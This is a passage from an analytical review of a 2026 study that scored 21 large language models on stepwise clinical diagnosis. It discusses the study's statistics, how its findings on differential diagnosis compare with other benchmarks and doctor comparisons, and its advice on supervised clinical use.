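Researchers have so far shown more interest in the study's findings than in its formula. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) cites the study to support assessing the differential before the choice of tests, but grades the differential on its own scale. An answer gets the lowest grade if it misses a critical diagnosis despite the available evidence, and a higher one if it covers the important alternatives in a sensible order. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning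 in Large Language Models*, a study protocol, describes PrIME-LLM as one of several recent approaches and notes that each study uses its own rubric. The common standard Succi hopes for does not seem to exist yet.

### Which models scored highest and lowest

According to Mass General Brigham, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest score, 0.78. Rao and colleagues place them in a leading group with both Gemini 3.0 models, Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-4.5. Many differences within this group were not statistically significant, so the study does not identify a single best model.

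Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. GPT-5, GPT-4.5 and the GPT-o1 models beat GPT-4o, Grok 4 beat Grok 3, and both Gemini 3.0 models beat the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 versions.

The paper is inconsistent about which model came last. The abstract and the press release name Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the results section gives its score as 0.64, with a range of 0.63 to 0.65. But another passage in the results section says Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest scores. Both statements can be right only if the models tied. Rao and colleagues put the full list in a supplementary table. The contradiction matters little, because the researchers describe Claude 3.5 Haiku as comparable to the early Gemini models.

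The averages for the five companies did not differ significantly, and Rao and colleagues warn readers not to choose a model based on them. Each average depends on which models the researchers included. Google's average combines Gemini 1.5 Flash, which ranked at or near the bottom, with two models from the leading group, so it doesn't show how well either the company's cheapest model or its best one performed.

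### What the statistical tests compare

Each of the 21 models went through the cases three times and received a PrIME-LLM score each time, which gave the researchers 63 scores. They treated each model's three scores as a group and compared the groups with an analysis of variance, which tests whether the differences between groups are larger than expected from the variation within them.

The F value was 50.96, meaning that the scores varied about 51 times as much between models as run-to-run variation alone would produce. Rao and colleagues then compared every pair of models with Tukey's test, which adjusts for the number of comparisons (210 for 21 models).

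These tests show that randomness in the models' answers is very unlikely to explain the differences, so the ranking would probably be similar if the researchers gave the same models the same 29 cases again. But all three runs used the same cases, so the tests do not account for the possibility that a different set might have suited other models better.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two sources of uncertainty prediction noise and data noise. If two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52, and each always gives the same answers, there is no prediction noise. Repeating the test would always put the second model ahead, but its lead could easily disappear on a different 100 questions because of data noise. Wang considers it enough to measure prediction noise only when the result concerns those specific questions, as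 in a driving test whose questions are public. The Mass General Brigham study uses its cases to draw conclusions about clinical reasoning in general, so data noise matters too.

More runs cannot solve this problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The variance of a model's average score is then:

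variance = (variance between questions + average variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n

K is the number of times the model answers each question, and n is the number of questions. A larger K reduces only the second term. In one of Miller's examples, answers are either right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0% to 100% across the questions. Three runs then reduce the variance by 44% compared with one. An unlimited number of runs would reduce it by only 67%, and the rest could be reduced only by adding questions.

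The effective n in this study is also smaller than the number of questions, because the questions are grouped by patient and one misunderstanding can affect several answers. When Miller accounted for this kind of grouping in results from Anthropic models, the margin of error tripled on one reading test with many questions about each passage, but grew by only 10% on another.

The choice of cases matters less for comparing models than for estimating how good one model is. All 21 models were tested on the same cases, and if the same cases are hard for all of them, an unusually difficult set lowers every score. Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in such direct comparisons. This gives the ranking some support, but Wang's results come mostly from tests with far more than 29 independent items.

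In 2023, ChatGPT's scores on individual cases ranged from 55.9% to 83.8%, which would fit a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the newer models' scores vary as much, the choice of 29 cases adds a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points to a model's accuracy (1.96 × 7 ÷ √29), or about 4 points to its PrIME-LLM score. The margin for a difference between two models would be similar if their case scores had a correlation of 0.5, and smaller if the correlation were higher.

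By comparison, Grok 4's scores stayed between 0.77 and 0.79 in the published results, a range that reflects only the variation between runs. The 14-point gap between the top and bottom models would very probably remain if the cases were different, but a gap of 2 or 3 points might not, even if it was statistically significant in the study.

Rao and colleagues say they also compared the models' raw accuracy question by question, which partly accounts for the choice of questions, but they do not give the results in the main text. For the PrIME-LLM score, they could have drawn 29 cases at random from their own set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ranking. Doing this several thousand times would show how often each model stayed in the leading group.

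### Reasoning models and the effect size of 2.60

Rao and colleagues classed 11 models as reasoning models, though some of these probably ran with reasoning switched off. The 11 averaged a PrIME-LLM score of 0.76, and the other 10 averaged 0.67. Other figures in the paper suggest the gap is closer to 0.07 than 0.09. The regression estimate of the advantage is 0.07, and the confidence interval for the other 10 models runs from 0.67 to 0.70, which would normally put their average at the midpoint, about 0.685.

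The researchers found that reasoning models were about 4 points more accurate. Squaring would also turn that difference into a gap of about 7 points, since 4 × 1.7 is 6.8. The advantage in PrIME-LLM scores therefore probably reflects the same difference in accuracy and is not additional evidence that reasoning models are better balanced.

The paper describes the effect as large, with a Cohen's d of 2.60. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large. But in the discussion section, Rao and colleagues call the gains "modest but significant".

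Both descriptions can be correct, because d depends on which variation the researchers divide by. Here they divide by the variation between scores that are each averaged over all 29 cases. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual questions, so the standard deviation is small and d is large. If accuracy on individual questions varied with a standard deviation of 20 points, dividing by that would give a 4-point advantage a d of only 0.2, which researchers usually call small. The published d shows that the two groups of models barely overlap, but not that a patient would notice much difference between them.

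Counting each run separately also makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The test treats the groups as 33 and 30 independent scores, although they contain only 11 and 10 models, and three runs of GPT-5 provide little more evidence about reasoning models in general than one does. This has little effect on d itself, because most of the variation within each group is between models. But it narrows the confidence interval, which Rao and colleagues give as 1.90 to 3.23 for a slightly corrected version of d. Counting each model once would widen the interval to roughly 1.4 to 3.7, and the difference between the groups would still be significant. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because some of the models, such as GPT-o1 and GPT-o1-Pro, are closely related.

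The researchers also estimate that a randomly chosen score from a reasoning model has a 99% chance of being higher than one from a non-reasoning model, though the usual conversion from a d of 2.60 gives about 97%. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is a prominent exception to this pattern. The study does not class it as a reasoning model, but it finished in the leading group.

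## What stepwise testing can and cannot show about diagnostic reasoning

Rao and colleagues attribute the low scores on differential diagnosis to the way the models reason. They write that clinicians "preserve uncertainty" and refine their list of possibilities as they learn more, whereas LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". They say newer models still do this, and that benchmarks that reward only a correct final answer may reinforce it.

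According to this explanation, a model drops all but one possibility too soon. The researchers observed only that the conditions a model selected did not match the answer key, which is a possible result of doing so. A model can also produce the same mismatch without settling on an answer too early.

### Were the lists too short?

Only lists that are too short would fit the authors' explanation, but strict scoring also fails lists that are too long.

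The accuracy figures offer a partial clue. Suppose a question has six options, each option counts as one decision, and a model names a single condition that is on the key. Its score depends on how many correct conditions the key contains:

| Correct conditions on the key | Score for naming only one of them |
|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 0.83 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.50 |

The models averaged about 0.75. Naming one condition every time could have produced that average only if the answer keys were short, with two or three correct options out of six. With longer keys, the models must often have named several conditions, so "single answers" would be an exaggeration.

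The models may still have selected too few answers, as most models did in Xu and colleagues' test on other subjects. If this tendency comes from training on questions with one right answer, a developer could perhaps correct it without improving a model's medical reasoning.

A breakdown of errors can show why a model scores lower on some steps than on others. *MedUPS* (2026) tested whether models could predict what came next in published reports of uncommon cases, then sorted the failures of its own best model by cause. The model got 58.7% of the questions about what to do next right, compared with 68.6% of those about findings. But none of its failures on what to do next were classed as clinical errors. In about three quarters of them, the model chose a defensible step that differed from the one in the report.

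That result probably understates the model's clinical failures, because an LLM sorted the failures and was told not to call one clinical if in doubt, and no clinician checked the sorting. But it suggests that a high failure rate can include many answers a doctor would accept.

The review at Peter Attia MD extends the authors' explanation, suggesting that the same tendency may also produce the high scores on final diagnosis, since a model that jumps to the most obvious answer will often be right once it has all the facts. The danger would be in the other cases, where the model needed a broader list of possible diagnoses to catch its mistake.

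Rao and colleagues could test this with the answers they already have. For each run that ended in a wrong final diagnosis, they could check whether the model had kept the patient's actual disease on its list at the first question. If the model had usually rejected the disease, early narrowing would be a plausible cause of the later error. If it had usually kept the disease on the list, the problem would be how it interpreted the results.

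Another test would repeat the differential diagnosis question, with the same options, after the laboratory results. Any change in the score would then reflect the new information rather than a different kind of question, although the correct list of diagnoses would be shorter by then.

### The missing comparison with doctors

No clinicians took the test, which is reasonable for a benchmark. But the authors' explanation also makes a claim about clinicians, because the paper's discussion contrasts the models with doctors who stay open to other diagnoses while they are uncertain. The study did not test that comparison.

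Doctors also commonly accept a diagnosis before ruling out the alternatives, a mistake medical educators called "premature closure" long before LLMs existed. If doctors had answered the same 29 cases, they might also have done worse on the differential questions than on the final diagnosis. In that case, the LLMs' lower scores on the differential questions would reflect the difficulty of the task rather than a difference between doctors and machines.

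Seventeen days after the Mass General Brigham paper, *Science* published a study that did include doctors. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series with physicians in six experiments. Five used written cases and o1-preview, an early version. The sixth used the full o1 model, which the Mass General Brigham study also tested, on 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

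In that experiment, o1 and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) wrote a differential diagnosis for each patient at three points: at triage, just after a nurse had assessed the patient; after an emergency doctor had seen the patient; and at admission to a ward or intensive care.

Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. They used the Bond score, which the team explained in its preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024). The score runs from 0, if nothing on the list is close, to 5, if the list contains the exact diagnosis. The table shows how often each list contained the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

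| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 succeeded in diagnosing 51 of the 76 patients, and the two doctors 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better doctor had narrowed to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two stages.

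### Why the two results can both be true

The Mass General Brigham team found that models struggle at the start of a case, while Brodeur and colleagues found that a model's advantage over doctors was greatest there. These findings are compatible, partly because the first is about models' own scores and the second compares a model with doctors. In the emergency study, o1 also did worst at triage, scoring 14.5 points lower than at admission, but the gaps for the two doctors were larger, at 23.6 and 19.7 points.

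The emergency study is also better suited to measuring the effect of information, because its task and scoring stayed the same at all three stages, while both changed along with the information in the Mass General Brigham study.

The scoring rules differ even more, because the Bond score gives full marks to any list that includes the right disease, whatever else the list contains or leaves out.

Another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments comes closer to the stricter rule. They measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses o1-preview listed from the triage information alone. These were dangerous conditions that three physicians had agreed on in an earlier study. The median across 18 cases was 92%, which means at least nine of the 18 lists left out at least one of these conditions. If only complete lists counted, the failure rate would be at least 50%, even without a penalty for extra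 diagnoses.

The doctors' results on this measure did not differ significantly from the model's. This is weak evidence because there were few cases, but it does not support the idea that doctors reliably keep considering dangerous diagnoses while models discard them.

The 20 cases in that experiment came in stages, from triage to test results, like the MSD Manual's. Graders using R-IDEA, a ten-point scale, gave perfect scores to 78 of o1-preview's 80 written answers and to 28 of 80 from attending physicians. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that R-IDEA in practice measures how well someone writes down their reasoning in a clinical note. Results on stepwise cases can therefore be near-perfect or very poor, depending on what the graders look for.

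### Long lists and short ones

*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd's Substack critique of the Science paper, argues that the paper's scoring favours models because they write longer answers. The prompt for the published cases set no limit on the number of diagnoses, and the scoring did not penalise wrong ones. In one case, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. The graders still rated the plan "helpful".

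The critique also notes that the model's advantage was smallest on measures that demand focused judgment, such as the cannot-miss diagnoses, and largest on a checklist for treatment decisions that mostly added points for each item mentioned. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the advantage on that checklist, where the model scored 89% and doctors without AI scored 34%. It explains less of the emergency department result, because the doctors and the model wrote the same kind of list there and the graders could rarely tell them apart, though a longer list could still have helped.

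Rao and colleagues describe models that collapse onto a single answer. If allenlimd is right, however, the models have almost the opposite fault, because they succeed by listing everything. Brodeur and colleagues' results on 143 published cases suggest the same. o1-preview put the correct diagnosis first in 52% of them and lower on its list in about another quarter.

A study from Kenya, *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, found a similar contrast between people and models. The clinicians, more than the models, frequently left out critical information. The models' answers were much longer, which may have left more room for alternative diagnoses, but they contained only slightly more irrelevant material than the clinicians' answers.

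The number of conditions a model names probably depends a good deal on how someone asks. Brodeur and colleagues asked for a differential diagnosis in free text, while the reader sorts a list in the MSD Manual. A model could write a long differential in free text and still reject too many options when sorting a list.

### When the model has to ask for the facts

Neither study required a model to gather information for itself, but a test built by Microsoft researchers does. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how they turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case.

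A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals only what the model being tested requests. If the published case does not include a requested test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it replied "not available", but that showed the model being tested which requests departed from the published case.

Nori and colleagues also added up what each investigation would cost. OpenAI's o3 model reached the right diagnosis in 78.6% of cases, at an average of $7,850 per patient. GPT-4o was correct in 49.3%, at an average of $2,745. Twenty-one practising doctors from the United States and Britain worked on 56 of the cases and were correct in 19.9% on average, at $2,963 per patient.

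The doctors may have scored low partly because they were all generalists, could not look anything up, and were given cases that the journal publishes because they are unusually hard. None of the patients were healthy, so the test could not show how often a model diagnoses disease in healthy people.

The most useful evidence for the premature-collapse explanation comes from comparing o3 on its own with o3 inside Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system that has one model play five doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of three likely conditions, for example, and another argues against the top-ranked one. Nori and colleagues read through cases where MAI-DxO and o3 on its own disagreed, and found that o3 alone often "seemed to anchor on initial impressions".

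In one case, a patient hospitalized for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. On its own, o3 fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. MAI-DxO raised the possibility early on that the patient might have swallowed something in the hospital, followed up with a question about hand sanitizer, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

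This example is much closer to what Rao and colleagues describe than a mismatch with an answer key, because the researchers could follow what the model did next. But they chose from cases where the two systems disagreed, so the example does not show how common the problem is. Across all the cases, the five roles raised o3's accuracy from 78.6% to 81.9%, which was not a significant difference, while the average cost fell to $4,735. The roles mainly kept o3 from ordering unnecessary tests, while weaker models gained more accuracy.

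The cost figures are also relevant to Succi's concern about unnecessary tests. He told Diagnostic Imaging that reaching the right answer through a wrong differential "also isn't okay" (Hall, 2026, *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*). His study could not measure the cost of extra tests. In Microsoft's study, which could, o3's diagnostic costs were more than two and a half times the doctors', though it also solved far more cases.

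*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (July 2026) gives the Mass General Brigham finding its most direct support. The study had 32 models request information one item at a time, then scored their diagnosis, treatment and differential reasoning separately. The models averaged 66.6% on diagnosis, 58.8% on treatment and 43.6% on differential reasoning, which was the weakest part for every model. Models that obtained more of the available information tended to be more accurate.

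The results came in the same order with other cases and another scoring method, so it is less likely that the low differential scores come only from the MSD Manual's answer keys. The size of the gap still means little, because a point on one scale may be harder to earn than a point on another. An LLM also graded the answers, and the researchers validated its grading against one haematologist.

### How well models revise their opinions

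Script concordance testing, which medical schools have used for decades, measures more directly how people revise their beliefs. Each question gives a short case and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a new fact. The test-taker judges how the fact affects that diagnosis or treatment. For the woman with headaches, the possible diagnosis might be bleeding around the brain, and the new fact might be that she has had similar attacks for two years. The test-taker would say whether bleeding is now much less likely, somewhat less likely, about as likely as before, or more likely.

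A panel of experts answers the same questions, and in the usual scoring, the most popular answer earns full marks and the others earn partial credit in proportion to their votes. If six experts out of ten choose "somewhat less likely" and three choose "much less likely", the first answer earns 1 point and the second 0.5. This avoids relying on a debatable answer key, because a test-taker who agrees with a sizeable minority of the experts still gets some credit.

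The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* applied the method to four models, using 750 questions from ten sources, nine of them previously unreleased. GPT-4o scored highest, at 63.6%, and o1-preview scored 58.5%. The researchers compared the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians. The models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

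McCoy and colleagues published a version in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, according to PCMed Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*. The best model in that version scored 67.8%, about the level of a first- or second-year student, according to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper.

o1-preview outscored doctors on several of Brodeur and colleagues' tests but did worse than them on this one. The difference may lie in the task, since naming the diseases that fit a patient depends more on medical knowledge than judging how much one more fact should matter. McCoy's explanation, reported in ICT&health's *AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, is that the models overestimate the importance of trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes. *A rubric landscape* also describes systematic overconfidence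 in the models' answers.

This is the best evidence for something like premature collapse, and it includes the comparison with doctors that the Mass General Brigham study lacks. But it measures something narrower than premature collapse. A model can overreact to each new fact without reducing its list of possible diseases to one, and the test does not require a list.

Doctors are also an imperfect standard for handling probabilities. In another of Brodeur and colleagues' experiments, 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants had estimated the chance of a disease before and after a test. Their estimates varied much more widely than those of o1-preview or GPT-4.

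*ER-Reason* (2025) combines script concordance with the stages of a real visit. Emergency physicians wrote the questions from patient notes, with three to five possible diagnoses per case. New facts are given in the order of triage, examination and admission. Recording how a model rates each diagnosis after each stage would show whether it rules out alternatives too early, which a single question about the differential diagnosis cannot show.

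### With and without a list of options

In *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026) tested how much a list of answer options helps a model. They gave the two models 162 cases from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, first with up to ten options and then with none. The Mass General Brigham study also tested both models, or versions of them.

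| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 88.9% |

Without the answer options, DeepSeek R1 diagnosed nine fewer cases correctly and Gemini 3 Pro three fewer. The effect of removing the options alone could be somewhat larger or smaller, because Bajwa and colleagues also changed the instructions, asking the models in the second version to play a senior clinician and give a differential as well as a diagnosis. *Benchmarking Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering Strategies in Microsatellite Instability Cancers* also found lower scores without options across nearly all its tasks and models.

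These drops come from questions with one right answer, where a list helps a model that has partly identified the disease. On a differential question, a list also supplies conditions the model might otherwise have missed.

A patient who types symptoms into a chatbot doesn't give it a list of possible conditions. The chatbot might do worse because it has to generate the conditions itself, or its answer might seem better because nobody compares it with a fixed set of options. Rao and colleagues could find out by running their cases with and without the list and having doctors grade the answers given without it.

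### How others received the study

Susana Manso García told Science Media Centre Spain that the study was robust and well designed. She considered the weakness in differential diagnosis the study's most important finding and a direct challenge to the idea of autonomous diagnostic tools.

She also objected that the models had no access to databases or other tools, which could make them look worse than they would be as part of a hospital system. Rao and colleagues agree, and intend PrIME-LLM for testing such systems too. She pointed out that a study of written cases cannot show what happens to patients, which the authors don't dispute. Finally, she noted that the PrIME-LLM score is new and not yet widely validated. The authors can't answer this objection yet, because nobody has tested whether a model with a higher score gives patients or doctors better advice.

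Some of Manso García's praise claims more than the study's design can support. She wrote that the study highlights hallucinations and a tendency to offer conclusions without justifying them. The evaluators only recorded which options a model had selected, so they measured neither. She also took the results as proof that success on closed-ended questions does not guarantee sound clinical reasoning. But the MSD Manual's questions are closed-ended too, so the results instead show that models do much better on some closed-ended questions than on others.

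Peter Attia MD called the results "a baseline, not a ceiling" and said it is not yet known whether better tools would close the gap in differential diagnosis. Reasoning models, which were also newer on average, scored better, and it took this as a hint that design matters.

Succi has given rather different accounts of how lasting the weakness is. In April, he told Healthcare Innovation that he believed it was inherent to LLMs, because they are pattern predictors that need as much information as possible and are not very good at getting it. In July, in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), he said that better training, benchmarks and system design could fix overconfidence. He may have meant two separate problems, but his paper treats them as closely connected.

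The evidence fits the second view better. His study never tested whether models can gather information, and o3 gathered it well enough to solve most of Microsoft's cases. Instructions can also change a model's behavior considerably. Managed Healthcare Executive describes a framework called BODHI, by researchers at King's College London and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that encourages models to express doubt and request missing facts. With it, the rate at which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question rose from less than 8% to 97%. But the researchers have tried it only on written cases, and asking a good question does not guarantee a better diagnosis.

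### Newer models

Companies have released several generations of models since Rao and colleagues finished their analyses in December 2025. Nobody appears to have published PrIME-LLM scores for the newer models, or a formal exchange with the researchers in the journal, so it is hard to say whether the 80% failure rate still applies.

*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a related study, tested models on prenatal diagnosis, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is newer than any Anthropic model in the Mass General Brigham study. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT-5 got every matching question right, and the models' overall scores equalled or exceeded those of a mid-career doctor. But on questions that described a patient, even the best model scored up to 25 percentage points below the department's chief physician. That comparison is with one senior specialist, whose scores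 most other doctors probably wouldn't match.

In the July study of 32 models, newer models did better overall but, like older ones, were weakest at differential diagnosis. The Mass General Brigham team's own accuracy figures have also risen since 2023. Together, these findings suggest that models are improving at differential diagnosis but are still better at other tasks.

### The advice on clinical use

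Rao and colleagues conclude that the most responsible role for LLMs at present is "targeted, clinician-supervised use in low-uncertainty tasks". The models they tested lacked the web search and optional reasoning that many patients' chatbots have, but received far more medical detail than a patient at home could provide. Because these differences have opposite effects and the study doesn't measure which is larger, it may underestimate or overestimate how accurately chatbots diagnose patients at home.

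But the case for supervision does not depend on the exact failure rate. Peter Attia MD compares medical AI to a new drug, which regulators approve only after seeing evidence that it is safe and effective in the people who will take it. By that standard, a company that offers a model for unsupervised diagnosis has to show that it works, and good results on written cases are not enough. The same argument applies to the studies in which models beat doctors. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, said of the Science paper in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that producing a good list of possible diagnoses is not the same as improving patient care.

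The advice to restrict LLMs to low-uncertainty tasks has weaker support. Succi's examples include drafting notes from a recorded consultation and sorting a radiologist's queue of scans. These tasks may well be low-risk, but the study tested neither.

Other doctors recommend almost the reverse. *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a guide for hospital physicians, advises using LLMs to build and rank differential diagnoses, especially in complex cases where the doctor feels stuck. It tells doctors to think the case through themselves first, and to avoid LLMs in emergencies and for questions about drug doses.

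Which advice is better depends on what the doctor does with the list. A doctor who wants a second opinion can ignore far-fetched suggestions and benefit from one good idea. For that purpose, it matters most whether the right disease appears anywhere on the list, as in Brodeur and colleagues' scoring. Rao and colleagues' stricter rule is more relevant when a doctor or patient uses the model to rule conditions out, because they need a complete list and a missing condition may go untested.

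Supervision is not a guaranteed safeguard either. In a 2024 randomized trial, doctors who could use GPT-4 did little better at diagnosis than doctors with ordinary resources. Brodeur and colleagues report median scores of 76% and 74%, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. Many of the doctors evidently did not follow good suggestions. A later trial with 58 doctors in Pakistan, described by Managed Healthcare Executive, found a much larger benefit, with doctors scoring 71.4% with an LLM and 42.6% without one. The LLM alone again did better on average than the doctors using it, but the doctors using it did better in about a third of the cases.

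Doctors may also trust a model too much. On a set of treatment decisions, doctors with GPT-4 scored 41%, GPT-4 alone 42% and doctors without it 34%. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that this might mean doctors unconsciously defer to the AI. The similar averages are weak evidence for that, since doctors with GPT-4 and the model alone could have made different mistakes. A direct test would be to give doctors some deliberately wrong answers, such as a differential that omits the most dangerous condition, and count how often they notice.
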